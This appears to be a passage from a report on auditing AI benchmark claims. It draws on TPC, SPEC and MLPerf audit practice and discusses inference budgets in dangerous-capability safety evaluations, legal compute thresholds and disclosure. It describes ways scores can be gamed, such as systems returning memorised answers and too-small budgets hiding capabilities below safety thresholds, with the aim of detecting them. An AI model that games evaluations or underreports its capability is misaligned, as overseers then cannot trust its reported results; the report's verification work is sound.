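Submitters in the closed division also have to run compliance tests, and the speed or accuracy measured in them must meet set expectations. MLCommons asks for two or three extra runs of at least ten minutes for each test scenario. The required tests depend on the model. A list from MLCommons has two tests for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, one for the language model Llama 3.1 405B and none for the older language model GPT-J.

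Some systems are also audited, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes the process. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, connects to the tested machine remotely and compares its hardware and software with the submission. The auditor then chooses benchmarks to rerun and checks that the speeds are within about 2% of the submitted ones. This takes between four hours and several days.

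The auditor can also check whether the software returns stored answers instead of computing them, by asking the company to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. If the software is computing its answers, they will become bad but take about as long to produce. If the answers stay good, the model did not produce them. Similarly, an AI tester can change the numbers in a mathematics question. A model that still gives the original answer has probably memorised it.

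| | TPC | SPEC | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Audit before publication, then 60 days | About two weeks, optional | 26 days, before publication |
| Cost to the tester | Auditor's fee plus $1,250 or $2,500 | Free for members, a fee for others | Staff time, compliance runs and sometimes an audit |
| Best at catching | Invalid runs, poor methods, wrong prices | Missing or inconsistent disclosures | Rule violations visible in code, stored answers |
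| Likely to miss | Facts the auditor takes on trust | False measurements, hidden optimizations | Practices that most submitters share |

### Corrections, penalties and advertising

When SPEC finds that a result on its website broke the rules, it replaces every score on the page with "NC", for non-compliant, and adds the reason at the top. The vendor can add a note about how it fixed the problem. SPEC keeps the page online to preserve the history. It also encourages vendors to correct mistakes in a system's description, for example when a product's name or default settings change before release.

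If TPC's members vote that a deviation is insignificant, the company has 30 days to add an explanation that estimates its effect on the score. If they vote that the result is non-compliant, TPC withdraws it and the company has to stop using it in marketing. AI leaderboards would do better to mark non-compliant scores, as SPEC does, than to withdraw them, because people will have copied the scores elsewhere and need to find out what happened to them.

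Each consortium also has rules for quoting results:

- TPC requires a date and a link to the official result with every claim. A person who knows the subject but is not an expert must be able to verify the claim from public information.
- SPEC requires the source and the date when the writer retrieved it. For CPU 2026, SPEC also lists the base score as a required part of any quoted result, with an exception for estimates. These fair-use rules override a benchmark's own run rules on the point, so a company that advertises a measured peak score should not wait for someone to request the base score.
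- MLCommons requires anyone comparing MLPerf results to identify which of them it has verified, and forbids comparisons with results from other benchmarks.

In September 2009, TPC fined Oracle $10,000 for breaking its advertising rules and told it to take corrective action. *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (Preimesberger, 2009) reports that Oracle had advertised in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that its database on Sun computers was faster than a published TPC-C result from IBM. Oracle had no official result when the advertisement ran and planned to announce one on 14 October. TPC had fined companies before but had never made a case public.

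TPC found that nobody could verify Oracle's claim, not that its system was slower. An AI developer that advertises a score weeks before it releases the settings similarly makes a claim that nobody can verify at the time. The fine was trivial for a company that was buying Sun for $7.4 billion, so the bad publicity was probably the greater penalty. The maximum fine under TPC's current policy is still $10,000, which applies only to members with another major advertising violation in the previous four years. For other members, the limit is $2,000.

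The rules are harder to enforce against a company that never submits a result. In June 2020, Nvidia announced that its computers had run a TPC data-analysis benchmark 37 times as fast as the previous record holder. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that about seven months later, in January 2021, TPC accused Nvidia of altering the benchmark and failing to submit official results. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with TPC to submit official results.

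### The limits of checking by vendors

Vendors largely run these consortia, and some of the procedures protect vendors more than the public. A TPC auditor who finds a problem in an unpublished result must keep it confidential unless the company agrees otherwise. MLPerf keeps its committee's votes and specific decisions secret, so outsiders can't learn which entries had to change or why.

Rivalry between vendors makes up for some of this secrecy, but only when one company's trick hurts the others. If a loose rule benefits all of them, none has a reason to object. Customers have a reason to object but little say. For example, universities can join SPEC at a discount and vote in its committees, but they can't vote in general membership votes.

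Reviewers can also take a long time to find problems they missed at first. When SPEC ruled on Intel's compiler, at least one of the affected results had been public for 17 months, and buyers may have relied on it. SPEC could still act, but TPC's 60-day limit would have required members to argue first that the violation was serious enough to reopen the case.

### Who checks AI scores now

Several organisations test AI models independently, with different rules for inference compute:

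| Tester | Inference settings | What it publishes | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Several effort levels in a common scaffold, with provider-specific set-ups labelled separately | Score and cost | Nonprofit |
| Epoch AI | On FrontierMath, a token limit that is now 1 million | Scores, the limit and changes to the benchmark | Research institute; OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems |
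| Artificial Analysis | Each model at several effort levels | A score for each level, and token and cost figures | Company with private investors |
| AISI | 2.5 million tokens for its trend line, up to 100 million in other tests | Results at several budgets | UK government |

An organisation's funding doesn't show who paid for a particular run, because a developer can give a tester free access to its model. Artificial Analysis has disclosed its own spending. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that it spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others, or roughly $430 per reasoning model and less than $30 for each of the rest. These models dated from early 2025 or before. A later run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort cost more than seven times as much as testing all 12 reasoning models. Testers should state who paid for each independent score and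 disclose any free credits.

These organisations mostly run their own tests rather than audit the developer's, so a different score doesn't mean the developer's score was wrong. Epoch AI's lower score for o3 came from a different version of the model and probably less compute. An auditor like the TPC's would have asked to see OpenAI's original runs.

### Obstacles to re-running an AI test

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, a checker can't count the reasoning tokens. The provider can instead cryptographically sign each usage record, which includes the model version, effort setting and number of reasoning tokens. A checker can then tell that the record came from the provider and hasn't been altered since it was signed. The signature doesn't prove that the provider counted correctly, and the provider is often the developer whose score is in question. For important claims, an auditor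 should therefore compare a sample of the signed counts with the reasoning text, under a confidentiality agreement.

**Changing and retired models.** A provider can update a model without changing its name or stop offering it. Dated versions solve the first problem if the provider keeps them unchanged. For withdrawn models, AI evaluators could adapt a rule from SPEC, which can replace a system's scores with "NA" (not available) if an important component becomes unavailable for 30 days or more within 90 days of the system's release. An AI leaderboard could keep the old score and add "model withdrawn" with the date. A checker could still rescore saved answers but couldn't rerun the test.

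**Private test questions.** Outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions are secret. The benchmark's owner can run it for them, publish a digest of the sealed transcripts, and let a reviewer open the transcripts if there is a dispute. The questions pass through the provider's computers during the test, so the owner also needs a written promise that the provider won't keep them or train on them.

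When re-running a whole test costs too much, a checker can re-run a random sample of the questions. Testing o1 cost $2,767 in one case, so re-running a fifth of the questions would cost about $550. A sample of this size can reveal a large error, such as a score from the wrong effort setting, but not a difference of a few points. The checker has to choose the sample after the developer has handed over its answers, or the developer could take special care with those questions.

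Before release, the developer decides who can test a model, for how long and at which settings. A tester who expects to need access again may hesitate to publish a bad result. The developer and tester can agree in writing beforehand on the settings, the tester's right to publish any result, and a new test after release. They should publish these terms with the score. After release, the tester can send some of the same requests from an ordinary customer account and check whether the scores and token counts match.

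### Checking a reported 80%

Suppose a developer reports 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions and a checker who follows the published settings gets 76%. The developer's run has 400 right answers and the checker's 380. If the two had used different questions of the same kind, the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 points.

The 4-point gap is 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so on this calculation sampling error could easily explain it.

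But both runs used the same 500 questions, so the calculation overstates the error. If the developer supplies its result for each question, the checker can look at only the results that changed. Suppose 50 questions went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The standard error is then

SE = √(50 + 30) / 500 = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The gap is now 2.2 standard errors, which chance would produce about 3% of the time. That is a reason to look for a difference in the settings, but it doesn't prove there is one, because someone who re-runs 30 honestly reported scores should expect about one gap this large. If 100 results had changed in one direction and 80 in the other, the gap would again be only 1.5 standard errors. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the two overall scores alone, which is a good reason to demand results for each question.

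The tolerance for an AI evaluation score has to depend on the score's standard error. MLPerf's 2% tolerance would not work because it allows a difference of only 1.6 points on a score of 80, and about a third of re-runs done in good faith would differ by more than that.

Before paying for more runs, the checker should compare the two sets of logs, in roughly this order:

1. **Questions, grader and unfinished answers.** If 25 of the checker's answers ran out of tokens and none of the developer's did, the token limit could explain the whole gap.
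2. **Model version, effort setting and tokens used.** If the developer's run averaged 20,000 tokens per question and the checker's 9,000, the runs probably had different effort settings or limits.
3. **Scaffold and tools.** A search tool that was available in only one run could easily be worth 4 points.
4. **Attempts, feedback and choice of run.** With these figures, picking the best of three runs would add about 1 point on average.
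5. **Prompt and sampling settings.** These are worth checking last, unless the prompts contain different hints.

If the logs show a difference in one setting, the checker can change it and rerun a random sample of the questions. Rerunning only the 50 questions that went from right to wrong would be misleading, because some would come out right the next time by luck. If the settings all match, the checker should repeat the full test. With five runs by the checker, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.4 points, and a gap that stayed at 4 points would be hard to explain by chance. The leaderboard should then show both scores, mark the developer's as "not reproduced" and let the developer add a short reply.

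### Who should enforce the rules

A **consortium** of developers and testers could write detailed rules and change them quickly, and its members would know where to look for tricks. TPC and SPEC also have trademarks, so they can object when someone misuses a benchmark's name. An AI consortium would need its own trademark, such as a "verified" label that developers want to display, because AI benchmarks belong to many universities, companies and nonprofits, and anyone can run the public ones. The consortium's main weakness would be that the few leading developers could agree on rules that suit them all, which might also bring them into conflict with competition law. Customers, academics and independent testers should therefore hold at least half of the votes.

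A **paid auditor** can see what outside testers can't, such as hidden reasoning, discarded runs and private scaffolds, so an audit is the best check on results from unreleased models. But an auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient. TPC certifies its auditors and can revoke the certificate, but still lets the audited company choose among them. It would be safer for the developer to pay a fee to the consortium and for the consortium to assign the auditor. The fee would be small compared with the cost of the largest test runs, but a university team publishing a minor result should not have to pay it.

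A **regulator** can demand records from a company that refuses to join voluntary schemes, and can impose fines large enough to matter to a large company. But laws change slowly, and a legal definition of "high effort" would be out of date within months. A regulator also covers only one country or region, while developers publish scores worldwide. It is better suited to enforcing general duties, such as not advertising false scores and keeping test records for a set period, than to deciding which scaffold counts as standard.

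The consortium is the best place to start, because benchmark owners and leaderboards can set it up without a new law. They could begin with SPEC's cheapest rule, which requires anyone who advertises a score to hand over the full record within ten working days of a request. A developer that refused would lose the "verified" label. Audits could be compulsory for scores that outsiders can't reproduce. A regulator would be needed mainly for developers that ignore the consortium or falsify their records.

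## Choosing and disclosing budgets for safety evaluations

Testers looking for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, need to find out what a determined user could get from the model with more compute. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes this task as evaluating models at the upper limit of their abilities. A company choosing a model wants scores at the settings its staff will use, but those scores are of little use here because someone planning harm can raise the effort setting above its default.

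Lower budgets still matter because they show how easy a capability is to obtain. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high-compute results indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while low-compute results indicate what people with less money could. A model that gives dangerous help for $5 is a larger risk than one that gives the same help for $5,000.

The right number of attempts also depends on who is assumed to be misusing the model, since pass@k is a fair measure only for someone who can test whether an answer works. A safety report should therefore describe the assumed misuser, including their money, skill and means of checking answers.

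### How a small budget hides a capability

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a model solves at least 20% of 50 tasks in a hazardous field. With 1 million tokens per task, the model solves 6 tasks, or 12%, and the developer reports that the model is below the threshold. But 30 of the 44 failed runs ran out of tokens. If all 30 had succeeded with more tokens, the model would have solved 36 tasks, or 72%, so with a larger budget it could be far above the threshold.

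Readers can make the same check on any "threshold not reached" finding. With 2 cut-off runs instead of 30, the highest possible score would be 16%, so the finding would stand, though a better scaffold or more attempts might still overturn it.

A small budget can also make a new model look no more dangerous than its predecessor, because newer models tend to gain more from extra compute. This weakens safety frameworks that rely on detecting changes between models. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes alert thresholds set below the company's "critical capability levels". If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. If the alert test allows 1 million tokens but customers can use 50 million, the extra tokens may use up part of this safety margin before anyone trains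 a new model.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more inference compute on hard problems, and published no safety results with it. Google had published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version, after a safety review. According to The Decoder, "exceptional differences" from earlier models prompted that review. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and that OpenAI published its Deep Research model card weeks late.

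The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the dispute in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. After correcting an initial statement, Google said that its framework did not require a new assessment for the upgrade, but that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share the results.

Brown thought the critics had missed the point, since "intelligence is a function of inference compute". He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. In his view, safety assessments should therefore estimate what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. If the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro had done this, he reasoned, releasing Deep Think would have changed little except to give casual users easier access to a good scaffold. Making such an estimate requires tests at several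 budgets and, for budgets that evaluators can't afford to test, a projection with a stated uncertainty.

Brown also noted that most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute was so effective. This is a weak excuse for Google, which updated its framework twice after OpenAI announced o1. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the first version to May 2024 and the updates to February and September 2025.

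Brown and many others assumed at the time that the upgrade was Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold. It turned out to run on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released shortly afterwards. The published scores show how much this matters:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

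The new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained on ARC-AGI-2 and 6.9 of the 10.9 gained on Humanity's Last Exam. Even with a good capability curve for Gemini 3 Pro, evaluators would probably not have predicted most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2. Deep Think is therefore a poor example of Brown's general argument, though the argument still holds.

Mowshowitz also believed that only the scaffold had changed, but he argued that Google needed more tests either way. If outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one from the start, and other developers should do the same with their models. If Google's scaffold was noticeably better, that scaffold needed its own tests. He added that much of the difficulty of using more inference compute lies in working out how to use it well. A product that lets anyone simply pay $1,000 for a $1,000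 answer removes that obstacle.

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published later that month, covers Deep Think. The company ran most of its dangerous-capability tests in that mode and found the model below every critical level. In cybersecurity, where the model had passed the alert threshold, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers accounted for inference costs, and showed no sign of greater capability even at high levels of inference. This supports Mowshowitz's view that a new mode needs testing, since nobody could have predicted this result from its scores on puzzles and exams. But the card doesn't give the inference budgets, so readers can't judge how high those levels were.

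The two positions are compatible if the developer declares the range of budgets and scaffolds it has tested. A new product within that range needs only a short check, while one that uses more compute, a better method or a new model needs its own assessment before release. One objection raised in a discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* was that the most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. That is a reason to repeat the tests after release, but it doesn't excuse a company from testing the specialised versions it already has.

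### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the number of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. Suppose a model can solve 9 of 50 tasks with 1 million tokens, 15 with 5 million, 20 with 20 million and still 20 with 40 million. A test at 20 million tokens is informative for this model, while one at 5 million would miss a quarter of the tasks the model can solve. AISI plans to report how many tasks a model can solve at each budget and how reliably it solves them, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from one that had too little compute.

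A score that stays at zero as the budget grows can look like a plateau, as it would have to a tester who stopped at 20 million tokens on The Last Ones. Testers are less likely to make this mistake if they count completed steps as well as full successes, because a model that completes more steps with each increase in budget has not reached its limit.

Testers can roughly estimate a starting budget from the time a task takes a person. By AISI's rule of thumb, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. These figures rise faster than the power law AISI fitted to its data, so they are only suitable for choosing a first budget. The tester should then double that budget to see whether the agent can complete longer tasks.

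Brown's $1,000 per task is far above most current budgets. AISI paid an average of about $10 for runs with a cap of 50 million tokens, so $1,000 would buy around 100 of these runs on a single task. Spending $1,000 on each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost $71,000 per model. A large developer can afford this, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising compute costs are squeezing safety evaluators, and that some have much less time with models before release. Developers should therefore pay for the compute in outside safety tests, and the report should state how long the testers had with the model.

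Falling prices are a reason to test at budgets above what a typical misuser could pay today. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 by a weighted average that excludes an outlier. At those rates, a capability that costs $1,000 now would cost between $14 and $37 a year from now. Much of the fall probably comes from newer models rather than cheaper use of the same model, and prices for hazardous tasks may fall at a different rate.

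### Projecting from cheap runs

AISI is developing methods to predict performance at high budgets from lower-budget runs, but considers it an open question whether this is possible. A simple projection shows how uncertain such predictions can be. Suppose a new model solves 40% of 100 mathematics problems similar to those in FrontierMath with 1 million tokens per run, and the tester wants to predict its score with 10 million. The six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath gained an average of 11.7 percentage points between these budgets, so the best guess is about 52%.

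The gains varied widely, with a reported spread of 11.0 points. If this is the standard deviation across the six models, the 95% range for the gain of one new model is

11.7 ± 2.57 × 11.0 × √(1 + 1/6) = 11.7 ± 30.5 points.

The multiplier 2.57 accounts for having only six models, and the square root accounts for error in their average gain. A cumulative score can't fall, so the gain is at least zero, and the projected score is between 40% and 82%. Even this range assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that the gains roughly follow a bell curve.

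If the safety threshold were 60%, the best guess of 52% would be below it, but much of the range would be above it. The developer should then treat the threshold as possibly reached or do more runs. Reporting only "52%, below the threshold" would be misleading.

Continuing a sample of the failed runs gives a much better estimate. Suppose the tester ran each problem five times, for a total of 500 runs, and 200 succeeded while the token cap stopped the other 300. If the tester saved those 300, it can pick 60 at random and let them continue to 10 million tokens. If 15 of the 60 succeed, about 75 of the 300 would have succeeded, which gives a score of 55%. The standard error is about 3 points, so the 95% range is roughly 49% to 61%. This takes at most 540 million extra tokens, compared with 2.7 billion for continuing all 300.

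Sampling works only up to the largest budget the tester can give a single run. Beyond that, the tester can only project the score, and should mark it "est." like any other projected score. Projections are least reliable when the model has not yet solved any tasks, because scores of zero don't show at what budget it will start to succeed.

### Declaring the maximum budget

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster at ICML 2026, proposes three rules for AI developers:

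- They declare the largest reasoning budget per call that a customer can set, and support it with signed interface specifications and logs.
- They test for dangerous capabilities at the maximum inference budget of the deployed product.
- They log full reasoning traces for high-risk uses and let auditors see them on request.

The poster suggests adding these rules to the EU's code of practice as technical annexes. It acknowledges that a written reasoning trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For models with downloadable weights, it asks for disclosure in the model card, because no provider controls how much compute people use to run them.

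A budget per call is too narrow for agents because, according to the poster, one task can involve hundreds of calls. With a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls can use 8 million tokens, and ten such agents can use 80 million. The declaration should therefore also cover the total per task and the number of agents that can work on a task at once.

A chat product's highest effort level and usage limits cap how much compute a user can apply. API customers can keep making calls until their money runs out, so the developer has to choose a limit for the evaluation, such as $1,000 per task, and justify it. Limiting what new or unverified accounts can spend would make that choice easier to defend, though someone misusing the model could open several accounts.

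### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10^26, together with a revenue threshold. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* how inference compute weakens this approach. A model trained with 10^24 operations might, with 10,000 times more inference compute, perform like one trained with 10^27. Someone misusing a model for only a few tasks could afford that increase on each one.

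Ruiloba Portilla tested this idea on published scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 reached with 111,300. He reports that each order of magnitude of training compute saved requires 1.4 orders more inference, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Over three orders of training compute, the token counts imply about 3,000 times more inference and his stated rate implies about 16,000 times more, so Ord's figure of 10,000 is plausible as arithmetic. But the trade-off may not hold over so wide a range, because Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores level off.

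Ord's position has softened. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025), he wrote that rapid growth in inference compute would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October he thought it complicated these thresholds but did not necessarily mean abandoning them, because the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training compute. He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use high inference, or thresholds based on capability tests with large inference budgets. He writes that the AI Act would allow capability thresholds but SB 53 would not.

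Training compute is becoming a weaker guide for other reasons too. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's disclosure in December that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. A 10^26 threshold applied to each model separately would therefore miss many leading models.

The disclosure comes from Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss can't replace safety tests at several inference budgets, because it is the same whether a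 customer runs the model at low or maximum effort.

### What current rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific of these rules on inference compute, although it sets no budget in tokens or money. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the binding AI Act. In the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that risk assessment should take account of the computing resources available at inference time, as far as they are reasonably foreseeable. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, which can be defined by inference compute, among other measures. A company could therefore make a new high-compute mode a trigger, but the code doesn't require it to.

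An appendix to the code covers full evaluations. As summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires methods, such as adapting test-time compute, that minimise the risk of underestimating a model and match the abilities of potential misusers. This is close to what Brown wants, but "match" is open to interpretation. One developer could assume a misuser with $50 and another a misuser with $50,000, and both could claim to have complied. The code would be easier to enforce if it required developers to state the assumed budget and how many runs reached it.

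In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, so it can't require a developer to disclose its budgets.

The leading developers handle high-compute settings differently. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in its high-compute mode. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported varying the compute for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in cybersecurity tests and some biological and chemical tests. OpenAI's policy is to test GPT-5.5 Pro separately for only some risks, which saves money but depends on correctly predicting which risks the extra compute will affect. Running a small sample of tasks in the high-compute setting for every risk area would test that prediction cheaply.

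### What to publish and what to withhold

A full report on a dangerous capability could help people misuse it. Even without the transcripts, a detailed curve of performance against compute could show them how much compute to use. But a public statement that a model "did not reach the threshold" is almost meaningless without the compute budget. The division proposed below gives the public enough information to judge the test without revealing how to repeat the model's successes.

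| Subject | Public | Evaluator or regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Highest budget tested, in tokens and dollars, and the share of runs that reached it | Budget at which the model first solved each task |
| Result | Whether the model reached the threshold, and whether its score was still rising | Full curve and the result for each task |
| Set-up | Effort setting, types of tools, attempts and feedback | Prompts, scaffold code and transcripts |
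| Projection | Range, method and highest measured budget | Data behind the projection |

Parts of this arrangement already exist in the EU. Under the code, developers send the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP, and the office must respect commercial confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes what independent evaluators should receive, including the model's reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, under strict security rules. Evaluators need those versions because refusals can hide what a model can do.

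Confidential access doesn't help readers much if the evaluator can't explain its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows this problem and a partial solution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Safety reports with confidential budgets or curves should include a similar table.

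In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check whether a safety test's budget was large enough and ask for more runs if it wasn't. Their contracts should let them publish their finding on the budget even when the company keeps the scores secret.
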